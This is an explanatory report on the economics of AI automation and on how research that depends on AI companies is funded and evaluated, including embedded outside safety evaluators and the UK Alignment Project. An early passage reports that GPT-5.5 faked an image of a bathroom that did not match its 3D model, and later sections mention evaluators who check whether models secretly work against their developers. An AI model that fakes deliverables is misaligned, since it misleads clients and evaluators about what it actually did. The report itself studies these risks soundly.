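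In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes to the testing. For Fable 5, the testers raised the spending limit from $30 to $150 per project and added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work.

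An agent that fails more than half the time can still take work from people. Suppose each attempt costs $150 and checking the result costs another $50. A client with an average project tries the AI first and pays a professional $633 only if it fails. If *p* is the AI's success rate, the expected cost is

$200 + (1 − *p*) × $633.

Trying the AI first costs $733 on average at a success rate of 15.8 percent, which is more than hiring the professional from the start, but only $572 at 41.3 percent, which is less. So a replacement needn't be nearly perfect to save money when a client can check the work and have someone else redo it. Trying the AI first wouldn't save money on a $200 project, because the attempt and the check alone would cost as much as the professional.

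Checking AI's work still takes skill. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, while human evaluators put it at 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to find out.

The index excludes physical work, direct contact with clients and projects whose results take a long time to judge. It therefore provides little evidence about aircraft mechanics, nurses or teachers, the kinds of workers that Acemoglu and colleagues think AI could help most. It also tests AI only on its own, not working with a person. A model that can finish 41 percent of projects by itself may be an even better assistant, though Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which people and AI together did worse than one of them alone.

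Their claim that AI is better suited to collaboration now looks doubtful for digital work that a client can judge on delivery. That weakens their case for a market failure, since companies may prefer automation simply because it works. The problem of lost rents remains, and could grow if AI can do more well-paid jobs.

### When steering works better than redistribution

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) use a theoretical model to show that it can make sense for a government to steer technology, even if the market is perfectly efficient, when helping people through taxes and benefits is wasteful. In the model, an innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour and if labour receives a large share of the income from making the product. It also matters how well off the affected workers are, which is why Korinek can favour a tool that helps poorly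 paid workers compete with better-paid ones.

Suppose a government can encourage one of two technologies. The first would add $100 million to profits, and the second would add $80 million to the wages of poorer workers. If the government lost 30 cents of every dollar it redistributed through taxes and benefits, it could turn the profits into only $70 million for the workers, so they would do better with the second technology. If it lost only 10 cents, they would get $90 million from the first and do better with that one.

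The case for steering at first strengthens as machines reduce the value of labour, then weakens. If machines became so good that the second technology added only $40 million to wages, the workers would do better with the first technology and the $70 million, even though the system of taxes and benefits is wasteful. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that policy should then rely more on redistribution, and that steering should aim more at people's well-being than at their productivity at work. Korinek's essay recommends steering technology now, while most people still depend on wages, and preparing other ways to share income in case wages stop being enough.

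## What have joint studies by universities and companies shown about AI's costs and benefits?

Companies own AI products and keep the records of how people use them, so much of what economists know about AI's effects comes from studies done with a company's help. These studies have found that AI helps many workers get more done and that beginners usually gain the most. Results for AI tutors range from a clear gain in Sierra Leone to an apparent loss in Maryland. Payroll records show that employment has weakened for young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, though nobody knows how much of the change AI caused.

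### Companies that tested AI on their own staff

The best-known workplace study covers 5,179 customer-support agents who answered technical questions from businesses. Their employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies, but some agents got it earlier than others. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared agents who had the assistant with similar agents who did not have it yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* also describes this method.

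The assistant raised the average agent's productivity by 14 percent and novices' by up to 34 percent, according to *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, adds that customers' messages became friendlier and fewer agents quit. The most skilled agents gained little, perhaps because the assistant mainly taught the others what the best agents already did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the evidence as consistent with this explanation.

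Only the employer knew how many problems each agent solved per hour before and after the assistant was introduced, though an outsider could have asked the agents whether they liked it. These figures do not show who gained financially. The assistant was what Acemoglu and colleagues call an expertise-levelling tool, which may eventually lower the pay of the experts whose methods it spreads.

*Generative AI in Action* is a newer field experiment on customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. It found signs that AI can disrupt the best agents' work, but an average can hide this. For example, if 80 agents become 20 percent more productive and the 20 best become 5 percent less productive, the simple average is still a gain of 15 percent. A manager who saw only that figure might require everyone to use the tool.

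For programmers, the main evidence comes from trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random group of its developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that access increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. Less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it.

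The 26 percent is uncertain. Its standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the usual 95 percent range is

26.1 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or about 6 to 46 percent.

Copilot probably helped, but a company deciding how many programmers to hire would want a much narrower range than that. The results also differed between companies. And results from a tool that completes code as someone types are a poor guide to the effects of agents that now write whole programs.

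According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the coding trials, and the academics analysed the data. Two of the paper's six authors worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The companies ran the trials as part of their ordinary business, so at least some of this research would probably have happened without public money, but the academics made the results available to everyone else.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports a series of experiments on customers in which an online retailer added AI to different parts of its service. Sales rose by 0 to about 16 percent, depending on the use. The retailer supported the project, and two Chinese public research funds supported co-author Lu Fang.

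The retailer could measure its sales very accurately, but an experiment inside one company can't show how many of the extra sales were taken from competitors. If a better search tool helps shoppers find something they would otherwise have gone without, both they and the retailer gain. If they would have bought the same thing from a competitor, much of the retailer's gain is the competitor's loss.

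### Records of what people ask chatbots

OpenAI has users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it can study AI use without relying on surveys, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort a sample of these conversations by topic while protecting users' privacy. OpenAI describes the study as the work of its economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming, based on 1.5 million conversations.

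By July 2025, about 10 percent of the world's adults had used ChatGPT. Most early users were men, but the gap between men and women had since narrowed dramatically, and use was growing faster in poorer countries. Gizmodo reported that about 80 percent of use was for practical guidance, finding information or writing. People used ChatGPT more for personal purposes than for work.

That last finding makes it hard to add up AI's benefits from workplace studies. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals or understand a medical letter may benefit a great deal without producing anything that an employer or a government statistician would count. Personal use can also do harm that no employer would notice.

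Anthropic's Economic Index, the source of the earlier figures on how businesses use Claude, matches conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Anthropic's own staff compile it, so it is not really a joint study, but academics can combine the published data with other records. Comparisons between editions can mislead because the March 2025 edition covers only Anthropic's consumer app, while later ones include businesses that build Claude into their own software. Those businesses automate much more than ordinary users do, so the share of automation could rise between editions even if nobody changed how they used Claude.

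Neither company's records show what happened after a conversation ended, such as whether someone who asked for a job application letter rewrote it from scratch or got the job.

### Payroll records and the gap for young workers

Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records provided by ADP, a company that handles payroll for other firms, to track employment month by month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that appeared in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

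They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4 percent.

The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs is therefore

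1 − (1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.10) ≈ 0.19, or 19 percent.

For every 1,000 jobs exposed to AI that young people held in November 2022, they held about 890 in June 2026. If those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, young people would have held 1,100. The 19 percent figure is the gap between 890 and 1,100, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 had existed before and the other 100 are growth that never happened. The gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they lost more of those they had. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

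The economists also used Anthropic's records to distinguish jobs in which people mainly use Claude to automate tasks from jobs in which they mainly use it to assist them. Employment of young people fell in the first group. In the second group, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is some of the best evidence so far that whether AI replaces or helps workers matters for employment. It doesn't show that companies use AI too much to replace workers and too little to help them.

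Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused. Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the economists compare occupations that need similar levels of education, so part of it could reflect a weaker market for graduates. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

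But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the economists excluded technology firms and computer jobs. By November 2022, the difference between more and less exposed occupations was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level, so the later fall was not just the end of an unusual boom. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the 19 percent figure should not be treated as a measure of AI's effect.

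Without ADP's payroll records, the economists would have had to choose between timely data and detailed data. Official surveys are too small to track 22-year-olds in particular occupations from month to month, and job advertisements don't show whether anyone was hired. The payroll records also reflect a company's later decisions not to hire people, which an experiment that gives AI to existing staff can't measure.

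### A trial of chatbots and loneliness

In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a trial on whether people might come to depend emotionally on a chatbot, another possible harm of AI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

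People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. Voice versions initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with typing, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Conversations about personal matters were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence.

The researchers chose the type of chatbot at random, but the participants decided how long to talk to it, so the link between longer use and loneliness may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it also can't show whether they would have been better off without one. A trial that randomly limited some people's use would answer that question more directly, although some of them would no doubt switch to another company's chatbot.

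Outside researchers can ask people how lonely they feel, but they cannot normally change a commercial chatbot's voice and compare the answers with more than 300,000 messages. OpenAI's participation made this possible. A company could use the same method to find the least harmful version of its product before a general release.

### AI tutors in three places

Some of the most careful trials have tested AI tutors, but some of their results are among the most confusing. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of the company's Gemini model in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, in Tennessee (*One Click Away*, 2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

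The effects below are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Place | Who made the tool | Who ran the trial | How much students used it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Google | Google and Fab AI, an education group | 69% spent at least 12 hours with it | +0.26 SD in eight weeks |
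| Tennessee | Khan Academy | Oreopoulos and Low | The typical student messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in a school year |
| Maryland | The university, using OpenAI's GPT-4o | The university | About 15% used it at least once | −0.29 to −0.37 SD in final grades |

The trial in Sierra Leone included 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, half of which used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Students worked in pairs at a shared tablet or computer. The teacher introduced each lesson, chose the opening questions and led a discussion afterwards. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, and the Gates Foundation supported the work. A separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and marked the tests without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini.

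The benefit varied greatly with students' initial mathematical skill. Google estimates that it rose by 0.195 SD for each additional SD of skill. If this relationship is linear, a student 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a student 1 SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges that the programme could therefore raise average results while leaving weak students further behind.

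It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Gemini itself. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the gain. But only the Gemini classrooms had the devices, the work in pairs and the new lesson structure. Comparing them with classrooms that used ordinary mathematics software in the same way would have isolated AI's effect much better.

The trial in Tennessee came closer to that comparison. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose grades in 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo is an AI tutor that gave students hints and questions instead of answers. Many students in the other grades also used mathematics software, but without an AI tutor.

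Students did a little better with the programme, but the gain was about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises alone. The AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have added little because students made limited use of it. Message records show that almost everyone tried it, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but this did not detectably change how much students used it.

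The test scores came from the school district, but only Khan Academy could supply the messages. Without them, the economists might have credited the AI with gains that probably came from extra practice. The Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a network that promotes randomised trials, paid for the study. Khan says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that Khan Academy had no part in designing or running it. Khan's summary emphasises a larger figure from the paper, 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation.

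*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial at a Maryland university whose provost wanted evidence before offering a new assistant to all 40,000 students. The provost also co-wrote the paper on the trial. The trial covered 30 instructors and 2,379 students, and the researchers randomly chose 15 instructors to have the assistant in their courses. Grades were lower in those courses, and students participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend university.

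Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that hardly any students used the assistant. That makes the result difficult to believe. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the average effect would be

share of students who used it × effect on each of them.

If the 15 percent of students who used the assistant accounted for the whole average drop of 0.29 standard deviations (SD), each would have lost about 1.9 SD, enough to move an average student to around the bottom 3 percent of the class. About 40 percent of the users had only one session with the assistant, so it is more likely that instructors changed how they taught, that the two groups of instructors differed by chance, or both. Thirty instructors is a small sample, particularly when they set and mark their own students' work.

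Even if the lower grades are real, they are weak evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward an answer. The rest left it set to simply give the answer. There is better evidence that students given an AI tutor may not use it to learn. The trial in Tennessee found the same thing with a tutor that withheld answers.

Other trials suggest that AI can help when instructors build it into their teaching. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students whose instructors had designed their own uses of AI scored 0.32 SD higher, mostly in supervised exams on paper, with a wide likely range of 0.06 to 0.59. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 earlier experiments, with a range of 0.08 to 0.29.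 The evidence is positive on average, but it doesn't justify buying a tutor for every student and expecting the average result.

### What a successful trial can still miss

Joint studies are strongest on results that companies already record, such as problems solved, code completed and goods sold. Companies also have their own reasons to measure these results, which affect their profits, but much less reason to pay for studies of people they did not hire or competitors that lost sales. Research on AI's costs can therefore face the same externality as AI safety, since the people who bear the costs often could not commission the research.

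Most workplace trials can also miss a loss of skill, because they measure what people can do while they have AI, which may be very different from what they can do without it. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. Students whose version was limited to tutoring did not do worse on the exam.

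The customer-support study offers some reassurance. When the AI assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they had it, so they seem to have learned from it. But these agents already had the job and practised it every day. Nobody has followed programmers or lawyers who trained with AI from the start for long enough to know what they can do in ten years. A company might not pay for such a study, because many of the workers will work somewhere else by then.

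Detecting rare harms requires far more people than most trials include. When a trial finds no cases of some harm among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the 981 people in the loneliness trial, that is 0.3 percent. A harm that affected 1 in 10,000 users would very probably not appear in such a trial, yet it would affect 70,000 of the 700 million people who were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI published its usage study.

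OpenAI's records cover enough people to include those cases, but researchers can't tell from a chat log whether a user who sounded desperate later recovered, lost a job or was hospitalized. To find out, they would have to link conversations to medical or employment records, with users' consent and strong privacy protection. They would also need a comparison group of similar people who did not use the chatbot and so are not in the company's records.

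## When can research that depends on a company be trusted?

A company that supplies the data for a study, or takes part in it, can influence what the public learns even if the researchers are honest and their calculations are correct. The best protection is to let outsiders choose the questions, check the raw data and publish unwelcome answers. Research on drugs and social media suggests that it is hard to secure all three. The outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026 have only some of these protections.

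### How a sponsor can shape the findings

A sponsor can get favourable research without faking anything. It can fund only studies it expects to go well, or invite researchers who already like its products. If it owns the data, it can share only some of it. Its contract may let it delay or block a paper. Even if the sponsor does none of this, researchers who hope to be invited again have a reason to soften their criticism.

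Suppose ten teams test whether a company's AI tool saves time. Five find that it saves workers 10 minutes a day and five find that it costs them 10 minutes, so on average it makes no difference. The company lets all five good results out but only one of the bad ones. The average published result is then

(5 × 10 − 1 × 10) / 6 ≈ 6.7 minutes saved per day,

although none of the six papers contains a mistake.

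A note saying that the company paid for the research would make readers suspicious, but they still wouldn't know that the true answer was zero. A public register that listed all ten studies before anyone knew the results would at least show that four were missing. Disclosure helps more with some kinds of influence than with others:

| What the company does | What readers learn from disclosure | What they still don't know |
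|---|---|---|
| Chooses the question | Who chose it | The answers to questions nobody asked |
| Chooses the researchers | Their past jobs and payments | What other researchers would have found |
| Controls the data | Which data the researchers never saw | Whether those data would change the result |
| Delays or blocks a paper | That a study is missing | What it found |
| Can refuse access next time | That the researchers were under pressure | What they left out because of it |

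Disclosure helps most when a company blocks a paper. If researchers can announce that the company stopped them from publishing, the veto may embarrass it more than the paper would have. Disclosure is least useful when researchers leave things out because they hope for future access, since readers can't see what was omitted.

### What drug research has measured

Medicine has the best measurements of sponsorship bias, because most clinical trial reports list their funders. In 2017 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, combined 75 earlier studies of industry funding. Together they compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable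 conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The evidence on side effects is less clear. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review found sponsored studies less likely to detect harms, but the 2017 estimate was too imprecise to confirm this.

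Some of the difference may arise because companies have good reason to test the most promising drugs. But the usual measures of trial quality did not explain the difference, and sponsored trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A company can run an excellent trial and still bias the result in its favor, for example by comparing its drug with a weak competitor.

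Openness about methods does not seem to stop results from favouring the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. They did so slightly more often in trials with published full plans than in those without (90 percent against 84 percent), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Only five of the 409 trials made their data available to others outright.

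These figures are a warning for AI research, but multiplying an AI result by 1.27 would not correct it. Thousands of drug trials are similar enough to compare, whereas AI studies measure outcomes as different as sales and loneliness, often on products that change within months. The direction of the bias is also harder to guess, because an AI company might gain from a worrying result that makes its model look powerful, while a drug company rarely gains from evidence that its drug is dangerous. As with drug trials, though, careful methods and a funding statement are not enough to make an AI study trustworthy.

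### Meta and the 2020 election

In the most ambitious attempt to keep company-dependent research independent, Meta worked with outside academics to study how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected the 2020 US election. In the experiments, some people deactivated their accounts, while others saw the newest posts first or stopped seeing reshared posts. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the project's observer as saying that the feed changes did not reduce political polarisation.

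The academics set themselves strict rules. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They had the final say on the design, the analysis and the wording of the papers, and they hired their own press team, which refused to meet Meta's. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the independent observer. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings, read internal documents and held 41 interviews with members of the two research teams.

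Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission". In Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview, Wagner explains what that meant in practice:

- Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test.
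- The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it, but they never had the raw data on individual users. They could have had it by becoming temporary employees, which would have meant taking Meta's money.
- Meta recommended finishing four of the 17 papers first. Its researchers expected those four to show the smallest effects, and when they came out many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political problems.
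- One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the company could have supplied such data after all.

Wagner did not accuse Meta of cheating. Experiments are quicker to analyse than the other studies, which is a good reason to publish them first, and the refusal of data may have been a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. A disclosure statement would not solve this problem, because outsiders can't ask for data they don't know exist.

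Because the academics refused Meta's money, they had to find other funds for assistants and publicity, which many researchers outside rich American universities could not do. A ban on company pay therefore works best when another funder will cover these expenses.

Meta could also describe the findings however it liked. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought his statement went further than the papers did. Meta had wanted to release it before the papers came out, but held it back after the academics objected.

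A more serious problem emerged in 2024, when critics argued in *Science* that Facebook's feed during the study was not its usual one. Around the election, Meta took emergency "break glass" measures that changed how its algorithm ranked posts, partly to limit misinformation. One of the experiments compared this algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. If the ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual because of the measures, the algorithm would have looked better than it normally was.

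Suppose that unreliable news normally makes up 10 percent of the ranked feed and 9 percent of the newest-first feed. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 7 percent, an experiment run then would show that the ranking algorithm reduces exposure to unreliable news, although the algorithm normally increases it. The result would be accurate for those weeks but misleading in general. Random assignment can't solve this, because the company has changed the feed that the researchers are testing.

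Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, argues that Meta should not get to decide when and to whom it reveals such measures. It also points out that no similar partnership studied the 2024 election. Meta had shown that such a project was possible, but it was not required to do another.

### Who pays AI's academics, and what they study

Company money is common in academic computer science. In 2020 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company. The figure is old, and it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings. But it means that a journal or government looking for an expert without industry ties may have few to choose from.

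Companies also have great influence over which safety questions get attention. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any major American university in the comparison. Yet only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when people use AI, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. The companies mostly studied how models perform in isolation and left research on bias to academics.

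The academics did little better, with 6 percent, so the gap cannot be due only to companies avoiding embarrassing subjects. Academics may find these problems hard to study without the companies' records of conversations. If so, grants for research on harms in use would achieve much more by including access to those records.

A dispute at OpenAI suggests a company's own economists can feel similar pressure. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, a co-author of OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, had left the company that September. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Unnamed sources told *Wired* that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that its economists do rigorous work that covers disruption as well as benefits.

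Outsiders can't settle this dispute because they don't know what OpenAI's economists wrote but did not publish. The usage study may be entirely accurate, but a company's silence about job losses is not evidence that there are none.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The newest arrangements put outside evaluators in the companies' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic said it lets someone else look and report because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, some of which would help criminals or competitors. It also says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

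Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) criticised part of the company's February risk report and said it expected a revised version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the private version, Anthropic also said it was plausible that the overall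 figure was above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the company's July models was low, but said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said that the material could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. That is far better than silent redaction, but the public still has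 to rely on METR's judgement without being able to check it.

OpenAI's version is more restricted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit, checks OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. All four organisations will publish findings, subject to OpenAI's requests for redactions and delay.

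| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out | Confidential information | Confidential information, and staff comments that it won't formally confirm | Confidential information, and all results on models it uses only internally |
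| What the evaluators can reveal about the limits | That redactions occurred, and how they affected the findings | How redactions and refusals affected the findings | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the findings |

The rule on staff comments could matter a lot. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The terms also bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

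Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, though it is supposed to screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The most troubling term is the ban on publishing results about internal models, because a company's strongest models are often unreleased. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so somebody with authority over the company will see those results.

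NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees but is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may be very useful, but it shouldn't count as an audit, because Goodfire is a possible takeover target.

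*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but without a deadline it could become a veto over publication.

The hope of future access affects even evaluators who take no payment. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes how METR's need for good relations with companies affected its work. Any company could have left the project without the public finding out. METR contested redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot. It also left out some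 unflattering claims that it considered neither firmly supported nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its honesty about the pressure it faces is a good reason to trust it more. But the pressure remains, because METR can't do this work without the companies, which can manage without it. A less scrupulous evaluator would face the same pressure and not disclose it.

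### Terms worth asking for

Companies can refuse any terms that they dislike, so researchers sometimes have to choose between limited access and none. Limited access can be worth having, as it was at Meta, where the academics could not have run their experiments any other way. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising evaluations around a developer's specific safety claims, which outsiders then try to confirm or disprove. That makes it harder for a company to move the target later. The cases support asking for these terms as well:

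1. The researchers choose at least some of the questions and publish their plans before they see any results.
2. The company can reject a researcher only because of security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest, and the team can say how often it did so.
3. The researchers analyse the raw data themselves, on the company's computers if privacy requires it. The company gives them a list of the data it holds and tells them about any product change that could affect the results.
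4. The company has a fixed time to comment, perhaps 30 days, and can get a longer delay only to fix a dangerous flaw. After the deadline, the researchers can publish without its approval.
5. Redactions protect privacy, security and trade secrets, but never hide a conclusion. Someone independent of both sides reads the full report and tells the public whether the missing evidence supports the findings.
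6. Results about internal models count as publishable, with technical details removed where necessary.
7. The researchers can reveal any refusal of data and any early withdrawal by the company.
8. A third party pays the researchers, and the agreement covers several reports, so that the company can't end their access because of one it dislikes.

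## How do governments and foundations fund AI safety research?

Governments usually fund AI safety research through competitions with published rules. Foundations hold competitions too, but they also approach people they want to support and can agree a large grant within weeks. Neither source is completely separate from the AI companies whose products are being studied. OpenAI, for example, supplied about a fifth of the money for the UK's main competition.

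### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million to fund research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13. By the time it announced the winners in February 2026, new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average project therefore gets about £450,000. The winners work in eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

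Universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. The lead applicant had to be employed by the organisation receiving the money, which ruled out most PhD students, but UK AISI offered to match independent researchers with a host. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and usually last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default, according to AISI's *How to apply*. Recipients can also get cloud computing and regular advice from an AISI researcher.

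AISI chose the projects in three steps:

1. Applicants sent a short outline with a rough budget. AISI judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and an application had to pass on all five.
2. An AISI researcher spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan.
3. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. Each of the fund's backers could also score proposals by its own criteria.

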